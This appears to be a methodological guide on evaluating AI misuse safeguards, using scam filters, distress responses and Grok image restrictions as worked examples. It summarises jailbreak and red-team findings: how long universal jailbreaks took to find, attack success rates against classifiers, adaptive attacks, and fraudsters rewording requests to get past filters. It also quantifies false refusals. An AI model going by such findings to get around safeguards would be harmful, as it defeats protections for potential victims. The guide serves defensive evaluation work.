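| Impact | The victim is left with the loss | Banks, police and courts | A new law makes banks refund victims |

Each entry in the last column could confound measurements of the event in its row and of every later event. An evaluator who measures how often usable scam text reaches users has to account for the first three changes, while one who measures victims' final losses has to account for all seven.

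The path is still only a set of assumptions about how one event leads to another. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 academic papers on AI ethics. It found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the database search covered papers only up to August 2023, so the finding doesn't apply directly to misuse safeguards in 2026. But it is a good reason to test whether a change in one event predicts a change in the next, rather than treat a plausible arrow in a diagram as evidence.

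### List the possible measures

After mapping the path, the evaluator can list what could be measured along it. The table lists these measurements for the scam filter, a chatbot's response to a user in distress, and a restriction on editing photographs of real people.

| Distance from the safeguard | Scam filter | Response to a user in distress | Photo-editing restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Answers that the filter blocks | Conversations that the system flags as risky | Edits that the tool declines |
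| Near | Conversations in which usable scam text reaches the user | Conversations in which a user at risk gets an unsafe response | Sexualised images of real people that the tool produces |
| Middle | Scam messages that reach recipients | Users who contact a helpline or someone they trust | Such images that users publish |
| Far | Payments that recipients make to fraudsters | Self-harm in the following weeks | Views of the published images |
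| Farthest | Money that victims never recover | Deaths by suicide | Lasting distress, blackmail or lost work for the people pictured |

### Tests for choosing a link

**Could the safeguard change this event?** Some figures that seem relevant fail this test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This shows how many people need a good response, but most of them were in distress before the chatbot replied, so the figure would be a poor measure of whether its replies had improved.

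**Is the event bad or dangerous in itself?** Rismani and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm that people experience. If a fraudster has usable scam text but nobody has lost money yet, the text is a hazard. It is still worth preventing because the fraudster has few innocent uses for it. A flagged conversation is neither, and an increase in flags could be an improvement if the system had previously missed people in distress.

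**Can the evaluator observe it for users with and without the safeguard?** Usable scam text meets this condition because the company can compare conversations with the filter on and off. The safeguard tests that Clymer and colleagues describe include this comparison in the grading, scoring each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same assistant's answer without safeguards). The company usually can't see whether a fraudster sends the text. But if the assistant could send emails itself, the company's logs would show the sending too, and the evaluator could measure one link closer to the victim.

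**How many other decisions stand between the event and the harm?** For scam text, the fraudster, the recipient and the bank each have a decision to make, and any of them can prevent the harm. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers, so most people who read such a message may not be fooled. When many decisions remain, a large improvement near the safeguard may reduce the harm only slightly.

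Different events often do best on different tests. Events near the safeguard are easier for it to change and easier to observe both with and without it. Events near the harm are more clearly bad, and fewer decisions remain before the harm occurs. A sensible compromise is to measure the event closest to the harm, among those that the safeguard clearly affects and the evaluator can observe in both conditions. For the scam filter, this is the share of conversations in which usable scam text reaches the user.

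### Why the nearest event may be a poor choice

The number of answers the filter blocks is a measure closer to the safeguard than the amount of scam text that gets through, and the company can collect it automatically. But this count has no baseline, because a filter that is switched off blocks nothing. The count can also rise while the filter gets worse.

Suppose that in one month 2,000 conversations would have produced usable scam text without the filter, and the filter blocks it in 1,000 of them. The next month more fraudsters arrive and the number rises to 4,000, of which the filter blocks 1,600. The number of blocks has risen by 60%, even though the share of scam text the filter stops has fallen from 50% to 40% and the number of conversations that give a fraudster usable scam text has risen from 1,000 to 2,400.

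Repeated attempts also make block counts misleading. If the filter blocks a fraudster five times and he gets the text on the sixth try, the log contains five blocks even though the safeguard failed. The delay may still have some value, since some people will give up. Clymer and colleagues measure it by recording how many harmful requests each tester completes over time. A safeguard scores well if it makes testers spend a week on something that once took a minute, but not if it only blocks them five times within that minute.

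Block counts are still useful for checking that the filter is running. If the number drops to zero overnight, something has probably broken.

### A response to someone in distress

OpenAI measured its 2025 changes mainly by the quality of ChatGPT's responses. It estimated that in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, responses that fell short of its guidelines had become 65% less common. On a deliberately difficult set of more than 1,000 test conversations, 91% of responses met the guidelines according to automated grading, compared with 77% for the previous version. Mental-health clinicians also judged 630 responses and found 52% fewer undesirable ones than with an older model, GPT-4o.

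These figures measure an event that the safeguard directly changes and OpenAI can observe before and after an update. They don't measure whether users sought help or harmed themselves. The link to harm is also less certain than for scam text, because people can disagree about which responses are bad. Across the mental-health areas OpenAI studied, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A response that describes a suicide method is clearly dangerous, but one that leaves out a helpline number might do no harm to someone who already has a therapist.

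That makes it worth looking one step further along the path, at whether the user contacts a helpline or someone they trust. A company could count how many people open the helpline link it provides, but people can open the link without calling, or call without opening it. Finding out what they did would require asking them.

The evaluator also has to decide how much of the exchange to grade as one event. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a separate conversation. OpenAI reports that updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Grading each reply in isolation would miss many of these cases, because the reply is unsafe only given what the user wrote earlier.

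### When the safeguard acts late

A bank's fraud check acts on the same path as the scam filter, but much closer to the victim. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures defences, because they are meant to limit the initial harm after someone has already used AI in a harmful way. The check acts on payments, so the bank should measure how many fraudulent payments go through and how much money they take. The amount of scam text an assistant produces would be a poor measure, since the bank can't change it.

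For the bank, fraud losses are both a proximal measure and close to the downstream outcome. The dilution that makes them so uninformative about the filter also largely disappears. If one bank handles the payments in 3,000 of the example's 10,000 monthly frauds, all 3,000 pass through its check, no matter who or what wrote the messages. A check that stops a fifth of them prevents 600 frauds, and the bank can see this 20% fall in its own figures without waiting for national statistics. The bank still depends on customers to report the frauds its check misses.

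Refunds act later still. Bernardi and colleagues would class them as a remedy, which reduces the damage after the initial harm. A refund scheme could return most of what victims lost without preventing any fraud, so counting frauds would miss its benefit. The appropriate measure is the money that victims never recover.

### When the output is itself the harm

With sexualised images of real people, the harm can occur as soon as the tool produces the image. After users got xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, the UK technology secretary announced in January 2026 that creating or requesting such images without consent would become a criminal offence that week, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s X restricts Grok photo editing amid concerns about sexualised images*. The offence doesn't depend on anyone sharing the image. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High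 Court to compel xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*.

Such an image can harm the person pictured without any further decision, so the number of images the tool produces is a proximal measure of the safeguard and a direct measure of part of the harm. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* cites deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour before the restrictions. Repeating the count afterwards with the same definition would be far more informative than counting declined edits, but it would need to include images that users never post. TimesLIVE's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that journalists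 could still get Grok to produce sexualised images privately until the day X announced the restrictions.

The scope of the restriction also matters. X said it had blocked all users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but had blocked them from generating such images only where they were illegal. TimesLIVE notes that xAI didn't identify those places. A tester who generates such an image where it is legal therefore hasn't shown that the block failed, even though the person pictured may be hurt just as badly.

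Publishing the images adds to the harm. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who works with victims of online harassment, told Reuters that the ease of publishing on X lets these images spread at scale. An evaluator should therefore record both how many images the tool produces and how many people see them. A restriction that halved the number of images but left total views unchanged would spare many people from being targeted while doing little to limit exposure.

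Images still online are less direct evidence of whether a restriction on creating them works. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation found explicit AI-generated content on the Grok platform in June. This is evidence that the company had failed to remove harmful material, but to judge the January restriction on creating it, an evaluator would also need to know when Grok produced each image.

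## Define the measure and count it correctly

After choosing an event to measure, an evaluator must decide how to count it. For the invented scam filter, the event is usable scam text reaching the user. An evaluator could defensibly count this in several ways, and the choice can determine whether the safeguard looks strong or weak.

### Say exactly what the number estimates

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including for whom and compared with what. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that evaluators of AI safety often leave it vague. The attack success rate, for example, is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain harmful help that succeed. Companies and researchers compare these rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a new safeguard works, but the rates often estimate different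 things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, a mismatch that enrolling more patients wouldn't fix.

They recommend specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals the attempts should represent, what resources the attacker has, and how to combine repeated attempts. For the scam filter, the written requirement already covers the first two and describes the attacker, but it doesn't specify how many accounts and attempts the attacker has. Changing any of these choices changes the quantity being estimated, even if the measure keeps its name.

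The rule for combining attempts can make an enormous difference. If each of 100 test requests has a 2% chance of success every time someone tries it, one attempt at each gives a success rate of about 2%. If testers try each request 50 times and count it as a success when any attempt works, the expected rate is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

But a single-attempt success rate of 2% across 100 requests could also mean that two requests always work and the other 98 never do, in which case 50 attempts at each would still give 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts while varying how random the model's answers were. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the most random settings, but how success was spread across the prompts changed a great deal. An evaluator worried about persistent fraudsters should therefore report the success rate after many attempts as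 well as after one.

The table defines the main families of measure. Each is a fraction, and many misunderstandings come from the bottom half of it.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that obtain harmful help | All attempts the testers make | How often real users try, and how good the help is |
| Graded helpfulness | Sum of the answers' scores, from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected answer) | All requests tested | Whether the unprotected answer was any use |
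| Effort | Hours the testers spend | Successful attacks they find | How quickly others could copy an attack |
| Prevalence | Harmful conversations or views in a random sample | All conversations or views in the sample | How severe each case is |
| Human uplift | Performance of people with the AI system | Performance of similar people without it | Whether anyone would attempt the task in real life |
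| False refusal rate | Harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks | All harmless requests | People who have stopped asking |

### What counts as a successful attack

To compute an attack success rate, someone has to decide which answers are harmful. The judge may be a person but is often another language model, because models can grade thousands of answers cheaply. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the judge. In the study, a group of small language models generated 225 attacks on GPT-4o and another 225 on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks asked for instructions for explosives, a phishing email, or help breaking into a computer system. The two target models judged each other's answers.

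The judges scored the attacks as successful 60.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 40.0% against Claude. One of the researchers then read every answer that a judge had counted as a success and kept only those that gave concrete steps someone could follow to cause harm. The resulting Effective Harm Rate was 45.8% for GPT-4o and 0% for Claude. The GPT-4o judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. A buyer who used the judges' scores to reject any model with a success rate above 30% would have rejected both, unaware that Claude had given the attackers nothing they could use.

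Claude's rate of zero is uncertain because a single person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can check whether a second reader would have agreed. The reader also saw only the answers that the judge had passed on, so any harmful ones that the judge missed would raise the rate. Riegler and colleagues also ran three automated graders with a published scoring guide. These graders rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful, partly because the guide gives credit for partial compliance. All three rated GPT-4o as more harmful than Claude, at 13.6% to 44.0%, so the ranking is better supported than either model's exact rate.

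### Graded helpfulness

The graded scores that Clymer and colleagues use capture partial help, which a strict yes-or-no criterion misses. This matters because getting past a safeguard can make the answer worse, and a simple count of successes would treat a damaged answer the same as an excellent one. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which models tricked into answering lost up to 92% of their accuracy on reasoning tasks.

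The average score can hide a serious failure. Ten answers that each score 0.1 have the same average as nine refusals and one complete answer. The second result is much worse for the scam filter, because a fraudster needs only one good message. Reporting the share of answers above a fixed score, such as 0.8, alongside the average would reveal the difference.

A score of 1 also means only that the safeguard took nothing away from the model's answer. If the underlying model writes scam messages too clumsy to fool anyone, an answer can score 1 and still be useless to a fraudster.

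### Effort needed to obtain harmful help

Some safeguards eventually fail but take attackers a long time to break. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of two models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across many harmful requests) for biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

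The experts' final attacks succeeded on 98% of requests for the first model and 89% for the second. Someone who saw only these rates would conclude that the safeguards had barely improved, although attacking the second model took far more work.

The 40-fold figure needs careful interpretation because the two times measure different activities. On the first model, the expert found and applied an already public vulnerability, so other people had done much of the work. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. If someone published that attack, the time for the next person could also fall to minutes, unless the company fixed the weakness first. The comparison also covers only two models and one heavily defended subject. The Institute reports that on one model a universal jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of request, so a single effort figure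 for a whole system would mean little.

The choice of tester matters too. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, which makes expert time a cautious measure if novices are the concern. But it also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. (Converting hours of effort into a change in risk takes further assumptions about how soon attackers give up.)

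Evaluators should also decide in advance how to record failed attacks. If a tester stops after 40 hours without success, the result is "more than 40 hours". Entering it as 40 understates the safeguard's strength, and leaving it out bases the average only on attacks that worked. A median avoids the problem as long as more than half of the testers succeed.

### Prevalence in real traffic

Testers choose their requests, so a system with an attack success rate of 20% could give real users thousands of harmful answers a day or none. To find out how often this happens, a company can take a random sample of its traffic and estimate the prevalence, which is the share of that traffic that is harmful.

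YouTube has for years published a measure like this, the violative view rate, which is the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. To estimate it, YouTube samples viewed videos and reviewers decide whether each one breaks the rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. Counting views instead of videos gives more weight to material that many people see. Google's *Transparency Report* shows that the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. Most of the fall came before 2020.

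These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, but they cover only sampling uncertainty. Google says they don't account for the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The measure also leaves out spam and livestreams, and it counts a view of a mildly offensive video the same as a view of an extremist one.

Changes in definitions or labeling can also move the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in early 2025, though viewers weren't necessarily seeing anything worse. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected how they labeled the samples. An evaluator can check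 for these effects by keeping some old samples and having current reviewers relabel them under the current rules.

A measured rate depends on the unit counted as well as the definition. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Both figures in each pair describe the same traffic, so someone could make the problem look smaller by reporting only the share of messages.

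These figures describe users' distress. To evaluate its safeguards, OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT responded badly, and for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions it did so in several ways:

| What OpenAI examined | Compared with | Reported result | Fall in bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent real traffic | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines | 65% |
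| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | Previous GPT-5 model | Compliance rose from 27% to 92% | 89% |
| 677 responses to difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired responses | 39% |

The 89% follows from the compliance figures, since failures fell from 73% to 8%. All three results could be right, because they used different conversations and judges and made comparisons with different earlier models. The result from real traffic is closest to what users experienced, but it is also the hardest to measure because OpenAI first has to find the rare relevant conversations. The company cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

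OpenAI's May 2026 update reported gains on difficult test conversations but gave no new prevalence figures. When warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These percentages are difficult to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. A 39% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 50% to about 70%, which would cut unsafe ones by 39%, or from 70% to about 97%, which would cut them by about 91%.

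### Human uplift

All the measures so far stop at the system's answer. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do, or in the number who succeed, because they have the AI system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI system / performance of people without it

The people working without the AI system should still have search engines and other ordinary tools, because otherwise the ratio would count information that anyone could look up as help from the AI system. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI system alone, to find out whether the person adds anything to its answer.

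In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, this ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval reaching 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand what size of uplift would raise a safety concern, for example a factor of five, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They also suggest that if a study finds no significant difference, researchers test whether the result rules out an uplift of that size. The laboratory trial can't rule out a doubling, but its interval excludes a fivefold increase for those novices and those mid-2025 models.

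A ratio doesn't measure how many people gain the ability. A rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift and adds four successful people per hundred, while a rise from 20% to 60% is only threefold but adds forty. Evaluators should therefore also report the difference in percentage points.

The ratio also breaks down when nobody succeeds without the AI system, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite value as a warning that the system may have given people a new ability. This is reasonable if they cannot do the task unaided. But when none of 50 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, and a single success in the group with the AI system would then be weak evidence of a new ability.

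For the scam filter, an evaluator could ask volunteers to write a convincing fake bank message, giving some the assistant with the filter and others the assistant without it. Such studies are slow and expensive, and researchers usually have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task. They are most useful when the main uncertainty is what people can do with an answer, as in laboratory work, and less useful when the answer is the finished product, as with a scam message.

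### False refusals and the trouble with counting blocks

A filter that blocked every conversation would score perfectly on most of these measures, so evaluators also need to measure how much the safeguard hinders innocent users, usually by the share of harmless requests it refuses or blocks.

In the invented example, 2,000 of a million conversations would contain usable scam text, and the filter stops 1,000 of them. If it also blocks 0.1% of the 998,000 harmless conversations, it makes another 998 blocks. It would then disturb only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but about half of its blocks would be mistakes, so readers need both figures to judge the filter.

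Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For every 100 billion pieces, that would allow up to 100 million mistakes. The figure doesn't show what proportion of Meta's removals were wrong, which someone whose post was removed would probably want to know.

The harmless requests in the test should also resemble those a safeguard is likely to get wrong. OpenAI checked whether giving ChatGPT notes about earlier warning signs made its responses worse in everyday chats, and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. But a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about suicide is more likely to be refused unnecessarily than someone having an everyday chat, so a test set should include plenty of requests from people like them.

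A company shouldn't present the number of blocks as harm prevented, partly because some blocks are false refusals. Suppose it makes the scam filter more aggressive, and the filter now blocks 0.3% of harmless conversations but catches no additional scams. Total blocks double from 1,998 to 3,994, but only because almost 2,000 more innocent users lose an answer. Blocks also increase when more fraudsters arrive, as in the earlier example of a worsening filter.

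The same applies to bans and removals. Meta says that it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The total is evidence of a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how many scam advertisements people saw. Both numbers also leave out the advertisements that Meta never found, so the 92% is a share only of those it did find.

Activity counts can also reflect the habits of a few offenders. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under a European code on disinformation, YouTube says it removed 76,212 channels in Cyprus for one type of manipulative behaviour and 70,558 in Germany, which has many times the population. A small number of operators can create channels in bulk, so these figures don't show that Cypriots faced more manipulation than Germans. YouTube also warns that the removals may be an overcount, because its rules cover more than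 the behaviour in question.

Even the count can be wrong. In 2024 Google raised its count of YouTube comments removed in one quarter from about 843 million to 894 million after discovering bugs in its reporting system. The extra 51 million removals had already happened, so the correction didn't change what viewers had seen.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When harm is rare, even a very good judge can distort the results. Two properties of the judge matter. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. The rate that the judge reports is then

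observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

False alarms can make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Suppose a scam filter reduces the true rate of conversations containing usable scam text from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the judge used to measure that rate has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. In 100,000 conversations without the filter, 200 contain usable scam text. The judge flags 180 of these and about 100 harmless conversations, so the observed rate is 0.28%. With the filter on, the judge flags 90 of the 100 that remain and again about 100 harmless conversations, so the observed rate is 0.19%. The observed reduction is only 32%, compared with a true reduction of 50%, because the number of false alarms stays almost constant.

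Rearranging the equation gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two observed rates, before rounding, this gives

(0.002798 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001798 / 0.899 = 0.2%

(0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 / 0.899 = 0.1%

and so restores the 50% reduction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in this example the changeover comes at about 1%. Most harms in real traffic are rarer than that, so an uncorrected comparison will usually make a safeguard look less effective than it is.

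The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which Lee and colleagues estimate from a calibration set of answers labelled by both humans and the judge. This set can contain a much higher share of harmful answers than real traffic does, because sensitivity depends only on harmful answers and specificity only on harmless ones. The method's confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the main sample.

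*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968), so its false alarm rate was about 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below the false alarm rate. Their method is reasonable for common events, but a judge with that specificity would not work for scam text with a prevalence of 0.2%, because nearly all of its flags would be false alarms.

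At such low rates, small errors in the specificity can greatly change the estimated reduction. If the scam judge's specificity were 0.9985 instead of 0.999, the same observed rates would imply that the true rate fell by about 69%, from 0.14% to 0.04%. Distinguishing these two specificities requires tens of thousands of harmless conversations that humans have checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is so weak that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

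Having people read everything the judge flags is often more practical. In the example, they would read 280 conversations from one sample and 190 from the other, and confirm 180 and 90 of them. This removes the false alarms and gives the correct 50% reduction without estimating specificity. Both rates are still slightly too low because the judge missed a tenth of the scam text, but this does not affect the percentage reduction as long as the judge misses the same share in each sample.

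That condition may fail, because an automated judge could tend to miss the same scam text that gets past the filter, particularly if the company built both from similar models. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.6 for the remaining text, people would confirm 60 cases instead of 90, and the filter would appear to have removed 67% of the scam text. The same problem arises when an evaluator calibrates a judge on one model and uses it on another. The GPT-4o judge that mistook Claude's refusals for compliance is an example. Evaluators should therefore calibrate the judge separately with the safeguard on and off, and keep the judge independent of the safeguard.

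The correction also treats the human labels as the truth. OpenAI reported 71% to 77% agreement among its clinicians, but some of that would occur by chance. If two clinicians each marked a random 20% of responses as undesirable, they would agree on 68% of all responses (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). When experts disagree this much about a harm, an evaluator should have several people label each response and report how the result changes with the strictness of the standard.

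### Sampling rare events

Finding enough harmful cases takes a lot of reading when only 2 in 1,000 conversations contain one. Reviewers who read 6,000 randomly chosen conversations can expect to find about 12. With 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.10% to 0.35%, which is too wide to tell whether the filter has halved the rate.

Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading if they read a larger share of the suspicious conversations and then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose a program marks 5,000 of a million conversations as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find scam text in 360, which implies 1,800 cases among the 5,000. They also read 5,000 of the other 995,000 and find one case, which implies about 199 more. The total is roughly 2,000, or 0.2%, and the interval narrows to about 0.18% to 0.29%.

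Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that single case among the unsuspicious conversations, since each case found there stands for 199. Not reading these conversations would save money, but the estimate would then omit every kind of scam that the program fails to recognise. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its search for conversations about mental-health emergencies. To find a useful share of them, it has to accept that many of the conversations its system flags are false alarms.

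### When the count is zero

Finding no harmful cases doesn't show that there are none. If reviewers examine n randomly chosen conversations and find nothing, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is approximately

3 / n

This "rule of three" gives the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For 1,000 conversations, that rate is 0.3%. Finding no cases in 1,000 conversations would not show that the scam filter had reduced the rate, because the rate was only 0.2% without it, and an unfiltered sample of that size would contain no scam text about 14% of the time. Reviewers would need to examine 3,000 conversations without finding a case to claim that the rate was below 0.1%, and 30,000 to claim that it was below 0.01%.

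The rule assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful case. If they read only what an automated judge flags, the limit becomes 3 / (n × sensitivity). For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.11% at a sensitivity of 0.9 and 0.5% at a sensitivity of 0.2, which is more than twice the rate without any filter. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that automated judges of AI agents that carry out transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect. It concludes that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge places no limit on the true rate unless humans have independently checked some of the cases.

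The limit also applies only to the kind of traffic or attack in the sample. For Claude's score of zero in 225 attacks, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1.3%. That figure covers only further attacks by the same group of small models on the same three tasks, and it holds only if the attacks were independent and the one human reader made no mistakes. The attacks were not independent, because the models built each round on the ones that had worked before. A skilled person who spent seven hours on the problem, as the AI Security Institute's expert did, might succeed far more often.

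## Estimate what the safeguard itself changed

Even when an evaluator counts scam text perfectly, the amount can fall for reasons other than the filter. Measuring close to the filter removes the influence of banks, spam filters and victims, but the assistant's users, its underlying model and attackers' methods still change from month to month. Some study designs hold these factors fixed, while others have to assume they changed equally for everyone.

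### The same requests with and without the safeguard

For the tightest comparison, evaluators send each request in a test set to the same model with the filter on and with it off, and grade all the answers in the same way. The users, the model and the attacks are then identical, so the only other explanation for a difference in results is chance variation in the model's answers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reran 700 prompts and found that 6.3% of the answers changed, even under settings that should have made them repeatable. Evaluators should therefore run each request several times in each condition.

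Anthropic used this design to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter both the user's request and the model's answer. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its refusal training and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added.

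The paper also measures false refusals against a baseline. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is a net increase of only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase is the right figure to report because the model refuses some requests even without the classifiers. The classifiers also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

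The apparent size of the effect depends on the test set. Sharma and colleagues had discarded attacks that failed even against a version of the model with no safety training, which helps explain the high baseline of 86%. They ran a similar comparison on a sample of prompts from human testers, who had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The baseline there was only 14%, and an earlier version of the classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The reduction was more than 80 percentage points on the first set and 13.5 on the second, but around 95% of the baseline on both.

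The paper's best results come from different versions of the classifiers, so they shouldn't be combined as if they described one system. In its best-known finding, testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point figure comes from a later version, which those testers did not attack. Evaluators should measure strength and false refusals on the same version at the same settings.

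A fixed test set also contains old attacks, whereas real attackers adjust to the safeguard they face. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a safeguard both ways. It gives the model several slightly altered copies of each request and follows the majority of its responses. On prompts that an automated attack had developed against an unprotected model, the safeguard cut the success rate by 22 points, from 76% to 54%. When the attack could adapt to the safeguard, it succeeded 65% of the time, only 9 points below its 74% success rate against the unprotected model.

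Outsiders often can't run this comparison because companies don't give them the unprotected model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards, and give government institutes access to the unprotected version. The researchers lacked that access, so they used a chemistry knowledge test to estimate what each model could do unprotected. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests. But o1 scored 70–75% on the knowledge test and Gemini about 45%, so o1's safeguards were holding back more capability. The test is a rough substitute, since a model may know chemistry and still give poor instructions.

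### Run the filter silently

A test set may look nothing like real traffic, so a company can run a filter in shadow mode, where it scans real conversations and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Each conversation serves as its own baseline, and the test doesn't deny innocent users an answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with the successor to Anthropic's classifiers. The new system screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The first check flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for the separate classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the system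 would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of the traffic.

To estimate how much harm the filter would prevent, reviewers have to check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and exclude flagged requests that the model refused anyway.

The main weakness of shadow mode is that nobody reacts to a filter they can't see. Suppose the scam filter, running silently, flags 1,000 of the 2,000 conversations that contain usable scam text. Once the filter starts blocking, perhaps 200 of those 1,000 fraudsters reword their request and get the text anyway. The number who obtain it then falls from 2,000 to 1,200, a 40% reduction instead of the 50% the company might have expected from the silent run. Over time, attackers may also share ways around the filter, which a month of silent running can't reveal.

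Shadow mode also lets through harmful answers that the company could now stop. When a mistake could be very serious, the company can keep its existing filter active and run only the new one in shadow mode.

### Assign users at random

To include people's reactions in the estimate, a company can switch the filter on for a random half of its users. On average, random assignment balances everything else between the two halves, including changes the evaluator never thought of, such as a new model or a new scam.

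*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 users. The filters made offensive content less visible but did not change how users behaved. Running the filters silently could have predicted the change in visibility, but only a live comparison could show that behaviour stayed the same.

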